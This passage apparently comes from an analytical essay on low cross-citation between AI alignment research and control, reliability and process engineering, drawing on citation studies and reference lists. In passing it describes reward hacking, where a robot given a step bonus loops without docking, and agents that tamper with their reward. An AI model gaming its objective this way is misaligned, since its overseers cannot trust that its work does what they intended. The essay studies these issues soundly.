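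Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) counted references in *How Does Research Evolve?*, but only within AI. They studied 32,559 papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. For 2022 to 2024, citations between these papers went to the citing paper's own field 1.99 times as often as chance would predict in language processing, 2.26 times in machine learning and 2.12 times in computer vision. They also report a range of 2.1 to 2.7 times, but it comes from links that a program inferred from the papers' texts.

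"Chance" means citations spread evenly over the collection, in which 41% of papers are about language, 29% about machine learning and 30% about vision. A ratio of 2.12 therefore means that roughly 64% of the vision papers' citations within the collection went to other vision papers. About 32% went to machine learning and only about 5% to language, although these fields share many methods.

None of the three studies includes an engineering field. Alignment researchers and engineers probably also cite mostly their own fields, since even close neighbours within AI do, but the studies give no figure for this. The gap between safety and ethics may also be a poor guide to the gap between safety and engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 papers that seriously tried to connect safety with ethics, often through the question of whose values an AI system should follow. None of the 59 worked on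 robustness or resistance to attacks, compared with a fifth of the papers that did not engage with the other field. Alignment researchers have a lot in common with engineers on those topics, so a safety paper that ignores ethics could still cite plenty of control theory.

### Three reference lists

The reference lists of a few influential papers give more direct evidence, but on a much smaller scale. *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which came out five years later, each set out an agenda for AI safety researchers. The nearest counterpart in control engineering is *Safe Learning in Robotics*, the survey by Brunke and colleagues.

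A reference in either of the two agendas counts as crossing over if the cited work presents or surveys methods for controlling, monitoring or verifying physical systems, or for making engineered systems reliable or safe. A reference in the control survey counts if it cites safety research by members of the alignment community. The last column of the table adds borderline cases.

| Reference list | References examined | Crossing over | With borderline cases |
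|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | 170 | 8 (4.7%) | 14 (8.2%) |
| *Unsolved Problems*, 2021 (third version) | 213 | 3 (1.4%) | 9 (4.2%) |
| *Safe Learning in Robotics*, 2021 | First 152 | 2 (1.3%) | 5 (3.3%) |

*Concrete Problems* cites eight engineering works: a book on H-infinity control, Basseville's survey of change detection, two papers on reachability, three on verifying aircraft and traffic controllers, and Steinhardt's paper with Tedrake. The three verification papers belong as much to computer science as to engineering, so a stricter count would leave five. The borderline cases are three operations research papers on making decisions with an uncertain model, a robotics paper that Schoellig co-wrote, a description of a self-driving car and an overview of safe exploration. *Concrete Problems* cites nothing from reliability engineering or process engineering.

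Amodei and colleagues cited work from well beyond machine learning. Their reference list includes six works by T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin, Denis Sargan, and Lars Peter Hansen, most of them on statistical methods that economists use, which is almost as many as the eight from engineering. A general lack of interest in other disciplines therefore can't explain why they cite no reliability engineering.

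A count of references also gives every work the same weight, whether a paper relies on it or mentions it once. Amodei and colleagues used the two reachability papers for side effects as well as for distributional shift. A robot that stops may do harm, for instance if it is carrying a heavy box, so they suggested starting from a policy already known to be safe and improving on it, which they compared to reachability analysis. By contrast, the three engineering works cited in *Unsolved Problems* had little influence on its proposals.

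Two of those three engineering references are a 1984 report on system safety in aircraft procurement and Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. *Unsolved Problems* cites them for the point that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. The third is a guide to failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part could fail and what would follow. The paper cites it as a hardware method that did not carry over to software, and predicts that software safety methods will not carry over to machine learning. It takes no technique from any of the three.

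The borderline citations in *Unsolved Problems* are three documents connected with the Boeing 737 MAX, a chapter on organisations that rarely have accidents, a report on earthquake safety and a review of alarm fatigue among hospital staff. The paper calls for detectors with few false alarms so that operators don't stop paying attention. Its source on this problem is the hospital review, although process engineers had published numerical limits on alarms more than twenty years earlier, after accidents such as Milford Haven.

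*Unsolved Problems* cites none of the eight engineering works cited in *Concrete Problems*, although Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both papers. It cites *Concrete Problems* itself, so a reader could still find those works through that paper's references.

Reference lists can also miss borrowing. *Unsolved Problems* illustrates its whole agenda with a "Swiss cheese model", in which several layers of protection each have holes but together stop most accidents. The psychologist James Reason made this model famous in safety engineering, but the paper cites none of his work in its 213 references. The missing citation here reflects uncredited borrowing rather than independent development.

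### What the control survey cites

The two alignment works in Brunke and colleagues' list are *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated tests, and *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Amodei co-wrote. The survey cites both as examples of benchmarks that control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers could share, not for an account of what could go wrong with AI. *Concrete Problems* is not among its 152 references. Three general reinforcement learning tools that Schulman co-wrote are borderline cases. They show that control engineers used an alignment researcher's software and algorithms, but not that they used his ideas about safety.

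At least 25 of the 152 references appeared in general machine learning or AI journals and conferences. So control engineers working on safe learning were regularly reading machine learning papers by 2021, even if they seldom cited work from the alignment community.

Brunke and colleagues' reference list also shares at least nine works with that of *Concrete Problems*, including a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, two papers on safe exploration, one of the reachability papers and the robotics paper that Schoellig co-wrote. Researchers call this overlap bibliographic coupling. It can show that two groups drew on the same literature even when neither cited the other.

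Amodei's paper cites Schoellig, the control survey's senior author, and the survey cites Amodei, which makes it harder to call their work on safe exploration independent. The pattern is much weaker for *Unsolved Problems*, whose only reference in common with the 152 is the safe exploration benchmark.

### How far three papers can take the argument

It is hard to tell whether 4.7% is low without a comparison. In Muntakim and colleagues' data, about the same share of citations in vision papers went to language papers. The comparison is loose because they counted only citations to papers in three AI fields, while the 4.7% is a share of everything *Concrete Problems* cited. Still, it shows that the share can be this small even between fields that are clearly related.

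Three well-known papers are also far too few to represent their fields. Bajcsy and Fisac set out to join control theory and AI safety, so including their paper would make the fields look more closely connected, while a paper on jailbreaking chatbots might cite no engineering at all. The counts are so small that another reader could change them noticeably by classifying two or three references differently. All three reference lists predate the safety cases that AI companies began to write in 2024, so they can't show whether borrowing that practice changed what people cite.

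A larger study could measure Muntakim and colleagues' ratio in both directions for each of the four engineering fields. Sorting the references would take some care, because a title search for "control" would count *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which is about video games, and *AI Control*, Paul Christiano's essays on alignment. It would also miss Basseville's survey, even though that appeared in a leading control journal.

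### Who belongs to AI safety?

All of these counts depend on how one defines AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defined it much more broadly than most alignment researchers would. In November 2023 they searched two multidisciplinary databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined an AI term with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added more by following up 11 influential works, screened almost 2,800 papers in all and kept 383.

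The largest group of papers in this collection dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that rewrite their own code or tamper with their reward. The researchers mapped which terms appeared together and found four clusters, one of which was about safe reinforcement learning, including the control of nonlinear systems, stability and constraints. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology.

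On this definition, many control engineers are already AI safety researchers. If one of them writes a paper about safe learning that cites a control journal, the citation counts as one within AI safety, whereas on the narrower definition it counts as one within engineering. Changing the definition can therefore move the boundary between the fields a long way, even if researchers keep reading the same work.

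The review describes the range of topics better than it supports its conclusion. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety grew out of engineering, partly on the evidence that the two have similar concerns, noting that one cluster "directly mirrors the principles of control theory". But similar concerns can arise independently, as they did for Routh and Hurwitz. Showing descent would require tracing citations or people, but the review counted topics. Its search terms also bring in papers on classifiers that tolerate wrongly labelled data, because their authors call them "robust". Some of those authors may never have thought of their work as AI safety.

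The selection leaves out work from both sides. The review excluded online forums such as LessWrong and most preprints, where alignment researchers publish much of their work. It also excluded papers whose results apply only to one narrow use, and process engineers often write such papers. A paper on keeping one type of reactor below its temperature limit could be excluded for this reason even if it dealt with the problem that alignment researchers call safe exploration.

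Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the safety half of their 2026 study on this collection and added papers, including preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Their finding that 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics is therefore based partly on papers by control researchers. To use the same collection to measure how often AI safety cites control engineering, someone would first have to decide which of its authors are control engineers.

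## Why did cross-citation stay low?

*Shorter Distances between Papers over Time are Due to More Cross-Field References* (2019) found that citations had spread more widely across subdisciplines from year to year, and that the chains of references linking papers had grown shorter between almost all subdisciplines. A general drift between fields therefore doesn't explain the gap between engineering and alignment research. The main possible explanations are differences in vocabulary, in the problems people work on, in the mathematical models their methods need, in where they publish, and in their motives, funding and training. Several of these can be true at once, but each would produce a different pattern of missing citations.

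### Different words for the same thing

If vocabulary is the barrier, researchers should miss each other's work even when the mathematics is identical, because they search for different terms. They should also start citing it once somebody translates the terms. The first prediction fits research on attacks against watermark detectors and classifiers well, since the two fields worked on the same problem but hardly knew of each other.

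Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, looked for such barriers across 12 million abstracts. They identified words peculiar to one subfield, such as "treebank" in language processing, and ordinary words with a special meaning there, such as "bias" in electronics. They then compared each abstract's share of this jargon with its paper's citations over five years. In both engineering and computer science, papers with more jargon of either kind were cited by a narrower range of subfields. But papers that used more ordinary words in special senses were also cited more overall, so researchers had little reason to change. Control engineers have many such words, including "plant" and "gain". As Lucy and colleagues acknowledge, this is only a correlation. A very specialised paper may contain more jargon and also have less to offer outsiders.

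The second prediction fits the evidence less well. People have been translating between control theory and reinforcement learning for years. The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas listed equivalent terms in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018): an agent is a controller, an environment is a system, and a reward is the opposite of a cost. The course notes *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) call cost and reward "trivially equivalent".

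Control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers sometimes use the same function under different names and for different purposes. Suppose a controller can add any amount u to a deviation x, and incurs a penalty of x² + u² at every step. Its best action is u = −0.618x, which makes the total future penalty 1.618x². Starting from x = 10, that total is 161.8. The first step adds a penalty of 138.2 and reduces x to 3.82, leaving a future penalty of 23.6. Because this total falls at each step, a control engineer can use it as a Lyapunov function to prove that the system is stable. With the sign reversed, it is the value function that reinforcement learning researchers train networks to estimate.

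Even so, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by researchers from both fields, describes a "significant gap" between the two communities. If a dictionary were enough to close that gap, it should have closed by now. Reinforcement learning is also much closer to control theory than most alignment research is.

Vocabulary may matter more because of the habits that come with it. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows that cost and reward are almost interchangeable mathematically, but argues that thinking in rewards tempts designers to invent bonuses that "motivate" a robot. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step until it reaches its charging dock, so the lowest-cost plan is the shortest route. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the dock, the robot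 can step away and back for a net gain of 1, and repeat this forever without docking. Keeping the original cost would have avoided this case of reward hacking. But people can also choose the wrong costs, as Wiener's bottle factory illustrates.

### Given and unknown objectives

Engineers can often use physics to work out which states are unsafe, while alignment researchers doubt that anyone can specify them correctly. Dean and colleagues describe a similar contrast. In their account, AI safety researchers ask whether a system treats all possible human preferences as uncertain and learnable. Researchers in human-in-the-loop autonomy start from how a particular domain works, and ask whether designers know where the boundary between person and machine lies and can control what happens there.

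If this difference explains the missing citations, most of them should concern objectives. *Concrete Problems* partly fits this prediction. It cites eight engineering works in its discussions of side effects, safe exploration, distributional shift and formal verification, but none in its discussions of reward hacking or scalable oversight.

The difference in problems gave alignment researchers less engineering to cite, but it does not explain why they overlooked work that did match. The 2016 proposal for trusted policies starts from a known danger, such as a crash, as Sha's switching rule did, but it does not cite Sha's paper. Keeping a supervisor attentive is much the same problem in a control room as in front of an anomaly detector, yet *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* took its evidence on alarms from hospitals. Engineers had also worked on unknown objectives at least since 1964, when Kalman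 asked which cost function a controller was minimising.

### Methods that need a model

Amodei and colleagues gave their own reason. They praised engineers who had formally verified the entire US federal aircraft collision avoidance system, but wrote that this community had "not focused much on modern machine learning systems". They thought formal verification was "often not feasible" for such systems.

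Proofs about a closed loop need a description of the plant, the system being controlled. Nobody has equations for a conversation like those the main control methods assume. Brunke and colleagues set out these assumptions. Adaptive control needs equations of a known form in which only some of the numbers are missing. Robust control needs limits on everything unknown, and works mostly for linear systems whose behaviour does not change over time.

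Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) tried to apply control theory to AI safety in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*. They concede that a direct, general transfer is hard, because control theory analyses explicit equations, while a neural network's behaviour is implicit in what it learned from data. Even basic terms can differ in meaning between the fields. Some AI researchers use "stability" to mean that a model keeps working when the data shift. The control-theory sense doesn't apply to a network that only labels photographs, because it has no motion to stabilise.

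Ullrich and colleagues therefore propose to sort AI systems into static, non-stationary and dynamic ones, and to define stability, robustness and sensitivity in terms general enough for all three. They call this approach "data control". They leave the definitions for each class to later work, so the proposal is not yet evidence that such a transfer would succeed. They also mention an option that already transfers widely, which is to limit an AI system or replace it with a conventional one when some measure crosses a safety threshold, but this restricts what the AI system can do.

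In 2016, *Concrete Problems* cited reachability analysis, which needs a model of the whole plant, but nothing from reliability engineering, where the 3/λ rule needs little more than a count of failures and hours. If the need for models had kept citations low, alignment researchers should have cited methods that work without models more readily than methods that need them.

Amodei and colleagues made almost the same complaint about modern machine learning in their next paragraph, which was about academics and non-profits concerned with superintelligent AI. They cited 11 works there and 3 in the paragraph about engineers. So they were willing to cite people who had neglected machine learning, and may have known the academics and non-profits better than the engineers. The need for models is a good explanation of why alignment researchers adopted few control methods, but a poor one of why they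 seldom mentioned engineering at all.

### Journals, standards and forums

Engineers publish much of their work in journals and turn settled practice into standards, which change slowly. Numerical limits on alarms took 15 years to move from an industry guide to an international standard. Alignment researchers often post their work on preprint servers such as arXiv or on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

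Speed is only one reason. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding machine learning venues: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Outsiders also have trouble joining the discussion. Transformer reports that new members of the Alignment Forum must first earn the trust of existing ones, even if they work on alignment professionally.

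If publication venue explains the low cross-citation, engineers should cite alignment work less than other AI research, because more of it appears where they do not look. Brunke and colleagues' survey fits this, since it cites many machine learning papers but hardly any alignment work. Researchers should also find papers from their own venues, but the evidence fits this prediction poorly. The 2016 papers on unfamiliar inputs left out Pomerleau's method, although he had presented it at a leading machine learning conference. His paper was 24 years old by then, so its age may have mattered more than its venue.

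### Motives, money and training

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw advanced AI as a threat to human existence, and describe the strong influence of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. By contrast, Dean and colleagues write that human-in-the-loop autonomy inherited mathematical proofs and duplicate hardware from fields such as aerospace, where failures kill people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that AI safety researchers tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophes that future systems might cause. An engineer trying to prevent refinery fires might not recognise this as the same subject as their own.

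Funding and training have tended to keep the groups apart. Coefficient Giving, a funder with ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. A small group of related donors supports much of the training for new alignment researchers. Ullrich and colleagues, by contrast, had a grant from Germany's research ministry and published in a journal on transport systems.

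Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their work as showing that close-knit networks and shared jargon give the community influence but also risk making everyone think alike. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes the community's members as spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. They are therefore not cut off from outsiders, but such a network may be better at spreading its own ideas than at taking in those of others.

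If social ties decide what people read, even researchers in neighbouring fields should complain about missing citations, and they do. Researchers in language processing told the publication Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, tend to "reinvent" existing methods. Both groups study the same models and can easily read each other's papers, so the need for equations cannot explain the gap between them. The complaint is anecdotal, but it suggests that a close community can overlook other people's work even when the other barriers are low.

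Both sides contributed to the low cross-citation. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". An engineer who shared that opinion would have had little reason to look for alignment papers, and perhaps some reason not to cite them.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what kept them from doing research with human subjects. Those with a technical background collaborated across disciplines less than those in governance or sociotechnical research. Respondents rated each barrier from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact):

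| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

In the survey by Bo and colleagues, practical obstacles mattered more to respondents than career worries. Alignment researchers may avoid learning control theory for similar reasons, since it also takes time and collaborators, but the survey did not cover engineering. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly through a conference that brings different disciplines together, and its attendees are probably more open to collaboration than most.

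AI researchers borrowed safety cases and hazard analysis once they needed to argue that a model was safe, despite the difference in motives. Social distance probably made borrowing slower and more dependent on personal connections, such as Steinhardt's with Tedrake.

### Did the missing citations do much harm?

Perhaps the gap cost very little. On this view, alignment researchers cited few engineers because their problems were different, and they could borrow a method whenever they had a use for it. The trouble that Ullrich and colleagues had with a general transfer supports this. Older results would also have differed greatly in their usefulness:

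| Older result | Later problem | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can average out a watermark detector's randomness (2009) | Classifiers that use randomness as a defence | Yes, because the same weakness can appear in both |
| Programs by different people fail on the same inputs (1986) | AI models that check one another | Yes, as a warning against multiplying their failure rates |
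| Limits on alarms per operator (1999) | Requests for permission from coding agents | Partly, because a limit does not show which requests matter |
| Estimating the density of training data (1992) | Recognising unfamiliar images | Hardly, because density can mislead when there are thousands of inputs |
| Computing a safe set on a grid (2005) | Conversations with a chatbot | No, because nobody can list the states |

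The opposing view is about right for the methods at the bottom of the table. A researcher who had followed the 1990s literature on density might have lost time on an approach that does not work for images. The view is much less convincing for the results at the top, which are warnings about how defences and tests can fail and can be used without a model of a plant. Nobody can say how much sooner machine learning researchers would have changed their approach to randomised defences if they had read the watermark literature, but reading it would have taken very little effort.

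An older method can also be useful for one part of a problem. Vernade and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with adaptive control in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot on which reinforcement learning researchers often test their algorithms. Each of its six joints roughly follows

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω²θ = τ/I + η

where θ is the joint's angle, ζ describes friction, ω is its natural frequency, τ is the motor's torque, I is the joint's resistance to turning, and η covers everything the equation leaves out. If I doubles, the same torque has half the effect, and a controller trained on the old joint will push too weakly. In the combined design, the reinforcement learner handles the high-level task of running, while adaptive controllers keep the joints following their reference motion as the joints' properties change. Vernade and colleagues report that this gave both high performance and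 continual adaptation. But somebody had already decided that the robot should run as far as possible, so the experiment does not touch the question of whether an objective is the right one.

Bajcsy and Fisac see a similar opportunity with language models. Control engineers have long designed the detector of a danger together with the response to it, and this principle can be useful in AI monitoring even where the proofs from control theory do not apply. Bajcsy and Fisac also think generative AI could help control engineers by supplying better models of people, because the hand-built ones they use now are too rigid.

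### What the bridges had in common

Most successful contacts involved people who already knew both literatures. The Learning for Dynamics and Control conference (L4DC) brought several of them together. It began at MIT in 2019, and its co-organiser Ali Jadbabaie told MIT News that the founders "felt the need to bring together the communities" of machine learning, robotics and control. The first L4DC website listed Claire Tomlin, who had co-written the two reachability papers cited in *Concrete Problems*, and Russ Tedrake, Steinhardt's co-author. At the 2019 conference, Angela Schoellig spoke about safety guarantees for learning-based control, and Anca Dragan, a co-author of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, spoke about how robots interact with people. Many of these links were older than the conference, so it probably strengthened connections more than it created them.

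Brunke and colleagues published safe-control-gym, a set of simulated control problems, so that control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers could compare their algorithms on the same tasks. They also put both fields' methods into one notation. The shared tasks and notation make it harder for either field to dismiss the other's results, but a benchmark like this can only test systems against objectives and constraints that someone has already written down.

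The conference also puts control research where machine learning researchers are likely to see it, since Proceedings of Machine Learning Research published the 2026 papers. But L4DC connects control with machine learning more than with alignment. The topics listed in L4DC's *8th Annual Learning for Dynamics & Control Conference* (2026) include safe reinforcement learning and safe adaptive control, but not language models, human oversight or reliability engineering. However, one of the listed speakers, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, co-wrote the proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI.

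Shared meetings do not always bring disciplines together. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that attempts to connect disciplines at the 2026 meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI "didn't quite work this year". The organisers of L4DC ask participants not to focus on flaws in other people's work, because this could drive them back into "separate sub-clusters of people only interacting within their own fields".
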